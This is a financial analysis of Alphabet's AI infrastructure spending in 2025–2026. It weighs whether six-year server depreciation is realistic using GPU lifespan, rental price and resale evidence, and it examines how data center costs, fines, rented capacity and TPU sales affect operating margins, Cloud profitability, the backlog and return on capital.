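In November 2025 Burry accused large technology companies of understating depreciation by extending the useful lives of their equipment, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that they would understate it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He calculated that by 2028 this would overstate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*.

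The argument has five steps:

1. Chipmakers bring out better AI chips every year or two.
2. Each new generation does more work for the same money and electricity, so older chips earn less.
3. Companies will therefore stop using AI servers after two or three years, or earn very little from them.
4. Spreading the cost over six years makes depreciation too low, and profit too high, in the early years.
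5. The cost that remains will reduce profit later, possibly in large write-downs.

The first step is well supported. Dubach noted that Nvidia now releases a new chip design every year instead of every two, and Google reached its eighth generation of TPUs 11 years after it began using them. But companies can keep using old chips after new ones come out, so the argument depends mainly on the third step.

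A charge of fraud is hard to support when companies publish the useful lives they assume and the dollar effect of changing them. Cooper argued that companies also have a reason to be realistic, because an estimate that is too long leads to higher depreciation or a loss later, which managers must explain to investors. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the loss may come years after the higher profits and, as Cooper acknowledged, companies may leave it out of their adjusted profit figures.

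Elder cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could record more than $680 billion of total depreciation over four years. Elder called this higher than Burry's estimate, but Burry's $176 billion is only the depreciation he thinks companies will leave out.

### How long the hardware works

Cloud companies have kept some Nvidia GPUs available until much more than six years after their launch. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after launch. Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the older K80 after about seven. Because these ages count from each chip's launch, a P100 that Google installed two years after launch would have worked for seven years at most.

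One often repeated failure rate is about 9% a year. It comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, which faulty GPUs or their memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli pointed out that Meta was counting interruptions, many of which a restart can fix. At Delta, an American research computer, the operators physically replaced only six GPUs:

| GPU | Number in use | Period | Replaced per year |
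|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 448 | 895 days | 0.36% |
| H100 | 608 | 146 days | 0.82% |

About 43% of the chips would fail within six years at a constant 9% a year, compared with 2–5% at the Delta rates. The H100 rate is based on only two replaced cards, and 146 days is too short to show how a chip behaves in its fifth year. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has better evidence on aging, having run 27,756 V100s at over 80% utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a serious memory fault.

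At the French supercomputer Jean Zay, GPUs do intensive work for five to six years and lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). During the intensive years, they are busy 85–94% of the time. Oak Ridge and Jean Zay are public research centers, so they face less pressure than a cloud company to offer customers the newest chips. But their experience shows that a GPU can survive more than three years of heavy use.

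*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building AI systems from discarded GPUs, describes many data center GPUs as due for replacement about every three years. That is closer to Burry's view, but the paper's prices for used chips are less favorable to him. In March 2026, A100s sold on eBay for about $1,900, or 16% of their original price, almost six years after the chip's release. A company that bought one at launch and depreciated it over six years would have had about 3% of the cost left on its books. The older V100 had lost 99.4% of its value and cost $60. The price data start three to four years after each chip's release, so they provide little evidence about the first three years.

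### What older chips still earn

Prices for renting GPUs have fallen sharply, as the critics' argument predicts, but older chips still earn much more than they cost to run. Zeoli collected these hourly prices:

| Chip | Early rental price | Price in 2026 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $4.10 in 2020 | $1.02–1.58 | 61–75% |
| H100 | More than $8 in summer 2023 | $2.75 in September | About two-thirds |

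The decline has not been steady. One-year contracts for H100s fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026 as demand exceeded supply. In September 2026 customers were still paying $2.75 an hour for an H100, a Hopper chip, even though Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said that "You couldn't give Hoppers away" once the next generation, Blackwell, shipped.

Running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, mostly for space in a data center, so even the lowest price in the table is two and a half times the running cost. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029, when the design will be nine years old. But a shortage of computing power is keeping these prices up. If supply catches up with demand, customers will probably stop using the oldest chips first.

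Zeoli also estimated what one H100 would earn over six years if its owner bought it in late 2023. The estimate assumes that the chip costs $40,000, including a share of the server, network and storage, that it is in use 70% of the time, and that its rental price is $2.35 in the last three years. The last column uses sum-of-years-digits, a standard alternative that charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on.

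| Year | Cash earned after running costs | Depreciation in equal amounts | Sum-of-years-digits depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $11,429 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $9,524 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $7,619 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,714 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $3,810 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $1,905 |
| Total | $101,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The chip brings in half its cash in the first two years, but if the company depreciates it by the same amount each year, only a third of the depreciation falls in that period. Profit on the chip therefore drops from about $25,800 in the first year to $5,300 in the sixth. This supports the critics' claim that early profits look too good, even though the chip lasts the full six years.

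The effect is strongest while a company is expanding quickly, because most of its chips are then in their early, profitable years. In Zeoli's model, straight-line depreciation equals 31% of the chips' cash earnings when the number of installed chips grows by 50% a year, and 40% when the number stops growing. Part of the profit on AI chips therefore disappears when growth stops, even if the accounting doesn't change.

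The H100 in this example recovered its cost in less than a year and a half because rents were very high in 2023. A chip that cost $40,000 and earned $2.35 an hour from the start would bring in about $12,000 a year and take 3.3 years to recover its cost, so it would lose money if its economic life were three years. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the typical payback for a new data center at a few quarters and argues that this offsets the risk of a short life. Such a fast payback may have been typical during the worst of the shortage, but it is a risky assumption for the equipment Alphabet is buying now.

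Lenders are more cautious than companies are in their accounts. Zeoli reported that loans secured by GPUs usually require repayment within three to five years and before the customer's contract ends.

### Limited power and lighter work

Limited electricity can either shorten or lengthen a server's economic life. If a data center has no spare power, an old server uses electricity that a newer one could use to do more work. If a new server does four times as much work with the same electricity, the company may do better by replacing the old one early, even if the old one still earns more than it costs to run.

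Companies cannot always replace old servers with new ones, though. The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) pointed out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that new chips may need new buildings, power equipment and cooling. An older data center may not be able to hold them without expensive changes. And when chips are scarcer than power, a company has good reason to keep its old servers while adding new ones.

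Companies can also extend a chip's economic life by moving it to less demanding work. A chip that is too slow to train the newest models can still run smaller ones or handle jobs that don't need an immediate answer. *DumpsterCluster*, for example, used cheap discarded GPUs to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

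Chips can remain useful after three years if they are moved to easier work, but they still lose value. A company that uses 100 old chips for a job that 20 new ones could do pays for more space and electricity. Buying the same computing power today may then cost far less than the old chips' value in the accounts.

### Where TPUs may differ from GPUs

Most of this evidence is about Nvidia GPUs, while Alphabet mainly uses TPUs for its own products. The best evidence on old TPUs comes from Alphabet's infrastructure chief, who said in October 2025, according to Zeoli, that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. By contrast, the popular claim that GPUs last only one to three years under heavy use comes from a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect.

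The infrastructure chief's statement is encouraging for Alphabet, but it covers only the TPUs that were still in service. Alphabet may have retired others earlier. Chips that old date from about 2017 and 2018, when Alphabet bought far fewer of them. The company was also short of computing power when he spoke. High utilization shows only that the chips are being used. Rajgopal argued that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the depreciation is right or that the investment was worthwhile.

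GPU evidence probably applies best to physical wear, since GPUs and TPUs use similar memory and work under similar heat. GPU rental and resale prices are less useful. Google sets the rental price of TPUs in its own cloud, and it only began delivering TPU systems to other companies' data centers in 2026, so there is no established market for used ones. Alphabet might therefore have trouble selling old TPUs it no longer needed.

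Alphabet has more control over how long a TPU stays useful than over how long an Nvidia GPU does. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of its CUDA software in August 2025, eight years after launch, which makes those chips harder to keep in service. Google writes the main software for TPUs and can support old ones for as long as it needs them. Alphabet also doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on a TPU, so a TPU may recover its cost sooner than a GPU that earns the same amount.

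The newest TPUs might be less flexible than older ones because they use separate chips for training and for running models. A training chip may be less efficient if it is moved to lighter work later, and no TPU from this generation is old enough to test that.

### How a shorter life would change profit

The table shows how yearly depreciation on the $120 billion of servers from the earlier example changes with their assumed life, assuming no resale value at the end.

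| Assumed life | Years 1–3, each year | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| Five years | $24 billion | $24 billion | $24 billion | 0 | $120 billion |
| Four years | $30 billion | $30 billion | 0 | 0 | $120 billion |
| Three years | $40 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | $120 billion |

Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was about $162 billion at an annual rate. Depreciating a single year's server purchases over five years instead of six would lower that by 2.5%. A four-year life would lower it by 6%, and a three-year life by 12%. The effect would grow as Alphabet bought more servers.

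A resale value would narrow the gap. If Alphabet planned to sell the servers after three years for 30% of their cost, it would depreciate $84 billion, or $28 billion a year instead of $40 billion. Cooper made this point to argue against comparing useful lives alone.

Depreciating servers over a shorter life lowers profit in the early years and raises it later, but it does not change the cash already spent. It generally does not change the tax bill either, because tax law has its own rules for deductions.

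The actual life of the servers affects future cash flow. At constant prices, replacing servers to maintain a fleet that cost $120 billion would take about $20 billion a year if they last six years and $40 billion if they last three. Alphabet could report the same depreciation in both cases for a while, so higher replacement spending would be an early sign that the six-year estimate is too long.

US accounting rules do not require companies to depreciate the main parts of an asset separately, which Cooper considers a more serious problem than dishonest estimates. Suppose AI chips make up $80 billion of the servers' cost and last five years, while the other parts cost $40 billion and last eight. The average life, weighted by cost, is still six years. But separate depreciation would be $21 billion a year for the first five years and $5 billion a year for the next three, instead of $20 billion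 a year for six. The difference is small in this example, but it would grow if chips wore out much sooner than the rest of the server.

### Late corrections and write-downs

If Alphabet decides that six years is too long, it will spread the remaining cost over the time left, without restating past profits. Annual depreciation would then be higher in the remaining years than if Alphabet had assumed the shorter life from the start. After two years, $80 billion of the $120 billion would remain to be depreciated. Cutting the total life to four years would raise depreciation to $40 billion in each of the last two years, compared with $30 billion a year under a four-year life from the start.

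Alphabet might also retire some servers early. Cooper reported that Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges for equipment it decided to retire around the time it shortened the estimated useful lives of its servers. Alphabet is more likely to take charges like this than one very large write-down, because the accounting test for write-downs is fairly lenient.

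Under Alphabet's policy, a fall in the market price of AI chips does not by itself require a write-down. The company first compares the assets' book value with the undiscounted future cash it expects them to generate. It makes this comparison for the smallest group of assets whose cash flows it can separate. Because the same servers can run Search, YouTube and Cloud, that group may be large, and strong advertising profits could hide a poor return on some of the chips.

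Suppose a group of servers has a book value of $60 billion and a market value of $45 billion. If Alphabet expects the servers to generate $65 billion of cash, it records no write-down. If it cuts that forecast by $7 billion, to $58 billion, it must write the servers down to their market value and record a $15 billion loss.

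## How the spending affects operating margins

Depreciation rose from 5.5% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.6% a year later. Excluding fines, the operating margin fell by 1.3 percentage points over the same period, partly because of depreciation and partly because several other costs also grew faster than revenue. The reported margin rose from 30.5% to 31.8% because a large European fine had lowered the 2025 figure.

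### Where the costs land

Alphabet records depreciation on the servers that answer searches or work for cloud customers in cost of revenues, and depreciation on the servers that researchers use to develop new models in research and development. A new data center also raises other costs, including energy, network capacity and pay for the staff who run the technical infrastructure, which Alphabet's July filing places in cost of revenues. That category also includes the hardware in the phones and TPU systems that Alphabet sells, payments for video content, and traffic acquisition costs (TAC). TAC is what Alphabet pays partners such as browser makers and phone companies to send it users, plus the share of ad revenue it pays to websites that show its ads.

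Ashkenazi gave these growth rates and causes for the second quarter on Alphabet's July call. Revenue grew 24%.

| Cost, second quarter of 2026 | Growth from a year earlier | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic acquisition costs | 10% | |
| Other cost of revenues | 22% | Depreciation, TPU systems sold, video content |
| Research and development | 32% | Pay for AI staff, depreciation |
| Sales and marketing | 18% | Promotion of the Gemini app and Search, pay |
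| General and administrative | 24% | Pay, legal charges |

Other cost of revenues, which includes most of the data center bill, grew slightly more slowly than revenue. Research and development grew much faster.

### Margins in 2025 and 2026

| Operating margin | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | About 34% | 32% | 30.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 36.1% | 34.0% | 31.8% |
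| Google Services, 2025 | 42% | About 40% | 38.5% |
| Google Services, 2026 | 45% | 41.8% | About 39% |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | About 18% | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| Google Cloud, 2026 | 33% | 35.6% | 36.2% |

Google Services consists of Search, YouTube, other advertising, subscriptions and devices. The figures marked "about" are calculated. The Services figure for the third quarter of 2026 assumes that shared costs outside the segments stayed at the second quarter's $5.8 billion. The 36.1% comes from MarketBeat's *Alphabet Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The company-wide and Cloud margins for the third quarter of 2026 come from Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026).

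Alphabet's operating margin fell by more than four percentage points between the first and third quarters of 2026, while Cloud's rose by about three. Revenue rose $7.8 billion from the second quarter to the third, but operating income slipped from $40.8 billion to $40.6 billion, so costs rose by about $8 billion. Third-quarter depreciation was $1.6 billion above the quarterly average for the first half, so it would account for at most about a fifth of the increase in costs.

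Even the second quarter's 34% operating margin had disappointed analysts. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) noted that revenue was 2.2% higher than they had expected but operating income was about as expected, so the extra revenue had brought in almost no extra profit.

### The yearly comparison without fines

Operating income grew 30% in the third quarter of 2026, from $31.2 billion to $40.6 billion. The 2025 figure was unusually low because of a $3.5 billion European Commission fine over advertising technology. On Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Ashkenazi said that quarter's operating margin would have been 33.9% without the fine.

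Alphabet recorded the smaller charge that Rijo reported, $1.0 billion for the Digital Markets Act fines, in the third quarter of 2026. The Commission fined Google on July 23 for favoring its own services in Search and restricting app developers in its Play store, according to RTTNews' *EU Fines Google Under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
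|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income as reported | $31.2 billion | $40.6 billion | 30% |
| Without the 2025 fine only | $34.7 billion | $40.6 billion | 17% |
| Without either fine | $34.7 billion | $41.6 billion | 20% |
| Operating margin without either fine | 33.9% | 32.6% | |

The fair growth rate is therefore about 20%, below revenue growth of 25%. The next table, calculated from reported amounts, shows how much of each dollar of revenue went to each of the main costs. The 2026 figure for traffic acquisition costs (TAC) is from ifeng.com (凤凰网).

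| Share of revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic acquisition costs | 14.5% | 12.8% | −1.7 points |
| Depreciation | 5.5% | 6.6% | +1.1 points |
| Fines | 3.4% | 0.8% | −2.6 points |
| All other costs | 46.1% | 48.0% | +1.9 points |
| Operating margin | 30.5% | 31.8% | +1.3 points |

Alphabet pays traffic acquisition costs (TAC) on advertising but not on cloud services, so TAC falls as a share of revenue as Cloud grows. That decline more than offset the rise in depreciation. The margin fell because other costs grew 30%, to about $61 billion. These include salaries, energy, rented computing capacity, TPU hardware and marketing. Much of this is also spending on AI, so depreciation alone understates what AI costs Alphabet.

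Legal charges also affect the comparison with the second quarter, when Alphabet recognized the $2.1 billion PriceRunner award. If all of it went into operating costs, the margin without it would have been about 35.8%. On that basis, the margin fell 3.2 points from the second quarter to the third, instead of 2.2.

### Cloud's margin and the research it does not pay for

Cloud's operating income rose from $3.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.1 billion a year later, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Over that year, each extra dollar of revenue added about 48 cents to Cloud's operating income. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the figure was 39 cents, still above Cloud's average margin. Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote in a note cited by Gerut that investors had worried the margin had already peaked.

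Outside Cloud, profit did not grow. Excluding Cloud's profit, the fines and the losses of Other Bets (ventures such as Waymo), Alphabet earned about $32.5 billion in both third quarters. This is Google Services' profit after Alphabet's shared costs. Services revenue had grown by $9.3 billion, but costs rose by about as much.

Cloud's margin includes the cost of the infrastructure it uses, including depreciation and energy, but leaves out some of the cost of the technology it sells. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models separately, under "Alphabet-level activities." Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* also lists items such as philanthropy, some finance and legal costs, and certain fines there. These activities lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Ashkenazi named shared AI research and development as the main cause.

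Cloud customers pay to use Gemini, so a stand-alone cloud company would have to develop a similar model or buy access to one. The next table shows what Cloud's margin would be if Cloud had to cover part of the Alphabet-level loss. The loss for the third quarter of 2025, about $4.5 billion, is calculated from the segment results.

| Part of the Alphabet-level loss charged to Cloud | Cloud margin, third quarter of 2025 | Cloud margin, second quarter of 2026 |
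|---|---|---|
| None, as reported | 24% | 36% |
| In proportion to revenue | 19% | 31% |
| Half | 9% | 24% |

Charging Cloud half of the loss roughly matches the share of Alphabet's AI computing that Ashkenazi expected Cloud to use in 2026. Half is probably too much, because the loss includes costs unrelated to AI and because Search would need Gemini even if Google had no cloud business. Cloud's margin improves by at least 11 points in every row, regardless of where Alphabet records the research costs. But the level of the margin depends on where those costs are recorded, so Cloud's 36% is a poor estimate of what Alphabet earns on AI as a whole.

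Comparisons between segments over time require the same caution. When Alphabet moves servers from training Gemini to running it for customers, the servers' cost should move from the Alphabet level to Cloud. Cloud's margin could then fall even if Alphabet's total costs don't change.

### Rented capacity and the SpaceX deal

Alphabet could not build data centers fast enough in 2026, so it rented computing capacity from other companies. Ashkenazi said in July that Alphabet would rent more in the third quarter as a "bridging strategy" until more of its own capacity was ready. She expected this to put "modest margin pressure" on Google Cloud.

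Renting servers costs more than owning them because the price includes the owner's profit and, during a shortage, a premium for immediate use. Rent also reaches the income statement sooner, because Alphabet expenses a six-month rental within those six months but spreads the price of a server it owns over six years.

On the same call, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler mentioned a computing deal with SpaceX, the rocket company that also runs AI data centers. Alphabet gave no terms. When another analyst asked about these deals, Pichai defended what he called "the bridge deal." He said some very large cloud customers needed capacity immediately, and that the cost over a few months "may be very high." He argued that those customers would bring attractive margins over several years, so it was worth signing an "upfront six-month deal" to keep them.

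In a hypothetical example, a customer pays Alphabet $100 million a month for three years. For the first six months, Alphabet serves the customer with rented computers that cost $150 million a month, losing $300 million in total. It then switches to its own servers, which cost $65 million a month, and earns $35 million a month for the remaining 30 months. Alphabet recovers the early loss in the 15th month and makes $750 million over the whole contract, a margin of 21%.

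If Alphabet's own capacity arrives six months late and it has to keep renting, the profit drops to $240 million. If the customer leaves after one year, Alphabet loses $90 million. Pichai's argument is therefore sound for customers with long, firm contracts, but much weaker for customers who may leave when computing power becomes plentiful.

In June, Alphabet signed a $5.8 billion short-term lease that was to begin in the third quarter. This may be the SpaceX deal, though Alphabet has not said so. The lease would cost $2.9 billion a quarter if it runs for six months, or about $1.5 billion a quarter if it runs for a full year. That is 1.1–2.3% of Alphabet's third-quarter revenue, or 5–9% of Cloud's, before counting any revenue from the capacity. Even the lower amount would be one of the quarter's larger new costs. Cloud's margin still rose by 0.6 points, so either revenue from the rented capacity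 covered much of its cost or the rest of Cloud became considerably more profitable.

Alphabet owns shares in SpaceX and reportedly rents from it. The rent lowers operating income, while changes in the value of the shares affect only net income.

### TPU systems and Wiz

When Alphabet sells TPU systems instead of renting out the chips, it records most of the revenue and cost at delivery, so the sale brings no later depreciation or rental income. Large deliveries can therefore push Cloud's revenue and margin up or down from one quarter to the next.

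In July, two analysts asked about the profit on these sales. Michael Nathanson asked whether the sales would earn less than Cloud's usual margin. Ashkenazi replied that Alphabet does not publish margins for individual products. She pointed to the benefits of Alphabet designing its own chips and said the sales opened up a larger market.

Nowak forecasts $84 billion of TPU sales in 2027, with 30% of the price left after direct costs. Adding those sales to Cloud's annualized third-quarter results would raise its operating income from about $44 billion to $70 billion but lower its margin from 36.2% to about 33.7%. Alphabet's overall margin would fall by only 0.3 points. Cloud's margin could therefore fall in 2027 even if its operating income rises. The calculation double-counts a few TPU sales already included in the third quarter and omits the cost of additional sales and support staff.

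Wiz also lowers Cloud's margin because Alphabet has to pay Wiz's staff and write off the acquired intangible assets, at about $1 billion a year. In a summary of the April call, Belcourt put the effect at a "low single-digit" number of percentage points for the rest of 2026. One to three points of Cloud's third-quarter revenue would be $0.3–0.9 billion. Unlike a short rental deal, the write-offs will continue for years, but their effect on the margin should shrink as Cloud's revenue grows.

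### Energy and the cost of an answer

Alphabet does not publish its energy bill, but one gigawatt of computers running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $610 million at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour. Nowak's figures imply that Alphabet would spend about $18 billion to supply one gigawatt of TPU systems, or $3 billion a year in depreciation over six years. Electricity would then cost about a fifth as much as depreciation. When demand is weak, electricity costs fall because idle servers use less power, while depreciation stays the same. Contracts with minimum purchases limit those savings.

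Efficiency gains are the main offset to these costs. Alphabet said in its June presentation that hardware and engineering improvements had cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% in 2025, and the cost of core AI responses by more than 30% since the release of Gemini 3. In July, Pichai said that answers in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, cost less than at any time since its launch.

These figures almost certainly describe the cost per unit of work, because usage grew so much. If each unit costs 78% less, Alphabet can do about 4.5 times as much work for the same money. Its products processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) a month in October 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion by June 2026. The cost per token would have had to fall by about 59% over those eight months to keep the total cost level. Falling unit costs can protect the margin only if they fall fast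 enough to offset the growth in usage, and Alphabet has not published its total cost.

In Search, more usage does not automatically bring more revenue. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reported that the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years in the third quarter. Search revenue growth slowed to 12% that quarter, from 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first. Each AI answer costs money to produce whether or not the user clicks on an ad, while Cloud customers generally pay for what they use.

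### What another $10 billion of depreciation would do

At its third-quarter pace, Alphabet earns $510 billion of revenue a year. An extra $10 billion of yearly depreciation equals 2.0% of that, so the operating margin would fall from 31.8% to about 29.8% if nothing else changed.

The revenue needed to bring the margin back to 31.8% depends on how much the new revenue costs to earn:

| Other costs for each extra dollar of revenue | Extra yearly revenue needed | Revenue growth needed |
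|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | 3% |
| 25 cents | $23 billion | 5% |
| 50 cents | $55 billion | 11% |
| 62 cents, the third-quarter average | $152 billion | 30% |

The first row resembles customers starting to use servers that were already running and paid for. In the last row, every other cost grows as fast as revenue, so revenue has to grow by the same percentage as depreciation. Alphabet is probably between the two. Cloud's recent results suggest that each new dollar of cloud revenue adds much less cost than the average dollar, while each TPU system sold needs new hardware.

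Alphabet's depreciation is likely to rise by more than $10 billion in 2027. The model in the earlier section on depreciation gave $48–55 billion, up from about $31 billion in 2026. After the July results, analysts expected 2026 revenue of $497.9 billion, according to Kataria. If revenue then grows 25% in 2027, depreciation would rise from 6.2% of revenue to 7.7–8.8%, taking 1.5–2.6 points off the margin. Revenue would have to grow 55–77% to keep depreciation at 6.2% of revenue. A repeat of the past year's 1.7-point drop in TAC would offset the low end of the range but not the high end. Alphabet would need slower growth in salaries, rent and other costs to make up the rest.

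### Why net income misleads

In 2026, gains and losses on Alphabet's stakes in other companies were large enough to hide the results of its own business.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $31.2 billion | $40.8 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Other income or expense | +$12.8 billion | +$98.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| Net income | $35.0 billion | $112.2 billion | $26.5 billion |

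Operating income was almost the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, but net income fell by 76%. About 71% of the second quarter's profit before tax came from other income, mostly unrealized gains on stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic.

The value of Alphabet's equity stakes fell by $8.7 billion in the third quarter. EconoTimes reported that the loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion after tax, or $0.55 a share. A year earlier, Alphabet had recorded a $10.7 billion gain. The 24% fall in net income is therefore a poor measure of the cost of AI.

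Excluding the gain and the loss, with the same tax rate applied to both, net income would have risen 24%, from about $26.7 billion to $33.2 billion. Also adding back the fines, assuming they were not tax-deductible, reduces the growth to about 13%. That is slower than the 20% growth in operating income without fines, partly because the rest of other income fell from $2.0 billion to $0.4 billion. Higher interest on Alphabet's debt probably explains much of that decline. The operating margin excludes interest, so it leaves out the cost of borrowing for the build-out.

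## Whether demand covers the cost

A common test for spending like Alphabet's is return on invested capital (ROIC), a year's operating profit after tax divided by the money invested in the business. A company that invests $100 and earns $15 a year after tax has an ROIC of 15%. Shareholders gain if the ROIC is higher than the return they and the company's lenders could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

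Alphabet as a whole earns a return on invested capital (ROIC) of about 42%, by a rough estimate from its July filing. Doubling first-half operating income of $80.5 billion and subtracting tax at the half-year's rate of 19% gives about $130 billion a year. Invested capital (equity plus debt, minus cash, securities and stakes in other companies) averaged about $310 billion. This ROIC is a poor guide to what a new data center earns, because much of the profit comes from Search, which Alphabet built over 25 years with far less capital.

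Another approach compares the added profit with the added capital. Excluding fines, third-quarter operating income rose by $6.9 billion from a year earlier, or about $22 billion a year after tax. Over the four quarters to September, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its depreciation by about $132 billion. The return on the added capital would be 17%, well below 42%. This estimate could be too low, because much of the new equipment was not yet in service and could not earn anything. It could also be too high, because it attributes all of the profit growth to the spending, including growth that Search would have had anyway.

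Outsiders cannot do much better, because Alphabet's businesses share their computers and Gemini's revenue appears in several places. A company that uses Gemini Enterprise pays Google Cloud. A consumer who wants the best Gemini models subscribes to Google One, which Alphabet reports under subscriptions, platforms and devices. When Gemini matches ads to searches more accurately, the benefit appears in Search revenue. Some of the return may be revenue that Alphabet would otherwise have lost to rival chatbots, and financial accounts cannot identify that revenue.

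Morgan Stanley's Nowak asked on the July call how Pichai's view of the return on invested capital from generative AI had changed in a year. Pichai replied that Alphabet had become "more bullish" but gave no percentage.

### Growth, usage and shortages

The best public evidence of demand is Google Cloud's revenue growth, which accelerated in each of the first three quarters of 2026. The table combines figures from Alphabet's April call, its July filing, Xinhua and Rijo.

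| Quarter of 2026 | Cloud revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Cloud backlog at quarter-end | Backlog of all Alphabet at quarter-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20.0 billion | 63% | More than $460 billion | |
| Second | $24.8 billion | 82% | $513.9 billion | $519.5 billion |
| Third | $30.7 billion | 103% | | $567.7 billion |

Second-quarter revenue was 10% above the $22.46 billion that analysts had expected, according to IEEE ComSoc.

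Sales of TPU systems, which Alphabet did not have in 2025, may explain much of the jump in Cloud's growth from 82% to 103%. Ashkenazi said in July that Cloud's growth had sped up "meaningfully" even without them, but those sales were still small then. In the third quarter, about $3.2 billion of TPU sales would have been enough to account for the whole jump. That amount is plausible, because Nowak's forecast implies TPU sales of about $8 billion in the second half of the year. In that case, Cloud services would still have grown very fast, but perhaps no faster than in the spring.

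On the October call, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that 18 product lines each bring in more than $1 billion a year and that both AI and the older cloud services contributed to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

Gemini usage is growing too. Google's models processed about 22 billion tokens a minute for outside developers and companies in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July, and Pichai put the number at 1 billion in October. The business figures are better evidence of a return on the spending, because business customers generally pay for what they use, while many people use the app for free.

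Alphabet is short of capacity, so its reported revenue understates what customers wanted to buy. But the shortage keeps prices high, and they could fall as Alphabet's competitors add capacity. The 2026 shortage is good evidence that Alphabet can fill the servers it installs now, but weaker evidence of what it can charge for their use in 2029.

### What the backlog covers

Rijo describes the September backlog of $567.7 billion as covering all of Alphabet, so it should be compared with June's company-wide $519.5 billion, not the $514 billion that Alphabet reported for Cloud alone. On that basis, the backlog grew by $48 billion, or 9%, in the third quarter. If the non-Cloud part stayed at June's $5.6 billion, Cloud's backlog in September was about $562 billion.

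Alphabet counts only contracts that customers cannot cancel in its backlog. In the first quarter of 2026, it began to include contracts with an original term of a year or less. Cloud's backlog nearly doubled that quarter. The new definition must explain some of the increase, but probably not much, because contracts that short are unlikely to total hundreds of billions of dollars.

In June, Alphabet expected to recognize about $260 billion, just over half of the backlog, as revenue within 24 months. That averages about $32 billion a quarter, slightly more than Cloud's revenue in the third quarter. Existing contracts could therefore support roughly the current level of revenue for two years. Growth would have to come from new contracts, customers without long commitments, and customers who exceed their commitments. Pichai said in July that existing customers were exceeding theirs by more than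 50%.

The timing also depends on how quickly Alphabet adds computing capacity, because it cannot recognize much of the backlog as revenue until it can deliver the service. If Alphabet follows its plans, its capital spending between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will exceed $300 billion, which is more than the backlog is due to bring in over a longer period. The signed contracts alone therefore do not pay for the build-out, although the comparison is harsh because the equipment will also serve Search and Gemini and will last beyond 2027.

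Backlog also measures revenue before costs. At Cloud's third-quarter operating margin of 36.2%, its June backlog would produce about $186 billion of operating income over the life of the contracts. If half of the Alphabet-level loss were charged to Cloud, the margin would fall to 24% and the operating income to about $123 billion. Both amounts are net of depreciation, so comparing them with capital spending would count the cost of the servers twice.

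### The customers behind the backlog

Critics worry that a few AI labs account for much of the backlog. Alphabet does not publish any customer's share, but Ashkenazi said in July that the majority of Cloud's backlog came from "typical GCP contracts from a broad mix of customers." GCP, or Google Cloud Platform, is the part of Cloud that rents out computing power and sells AI and data services.

This is the best available reply to the critics, but it is imprecise. A majority of $513.9 billion could be as little as $257 billion, and a handful of very large contracts could make up the rest. Later on the call, Ashkenazi said that the "vast majority" of the backlog was GCP agreements, but this only distinguished cloud contracts from sales of TPU systems. It does not show how much of the backlog comes from AI laboratories, which can also sign cloud contracts.

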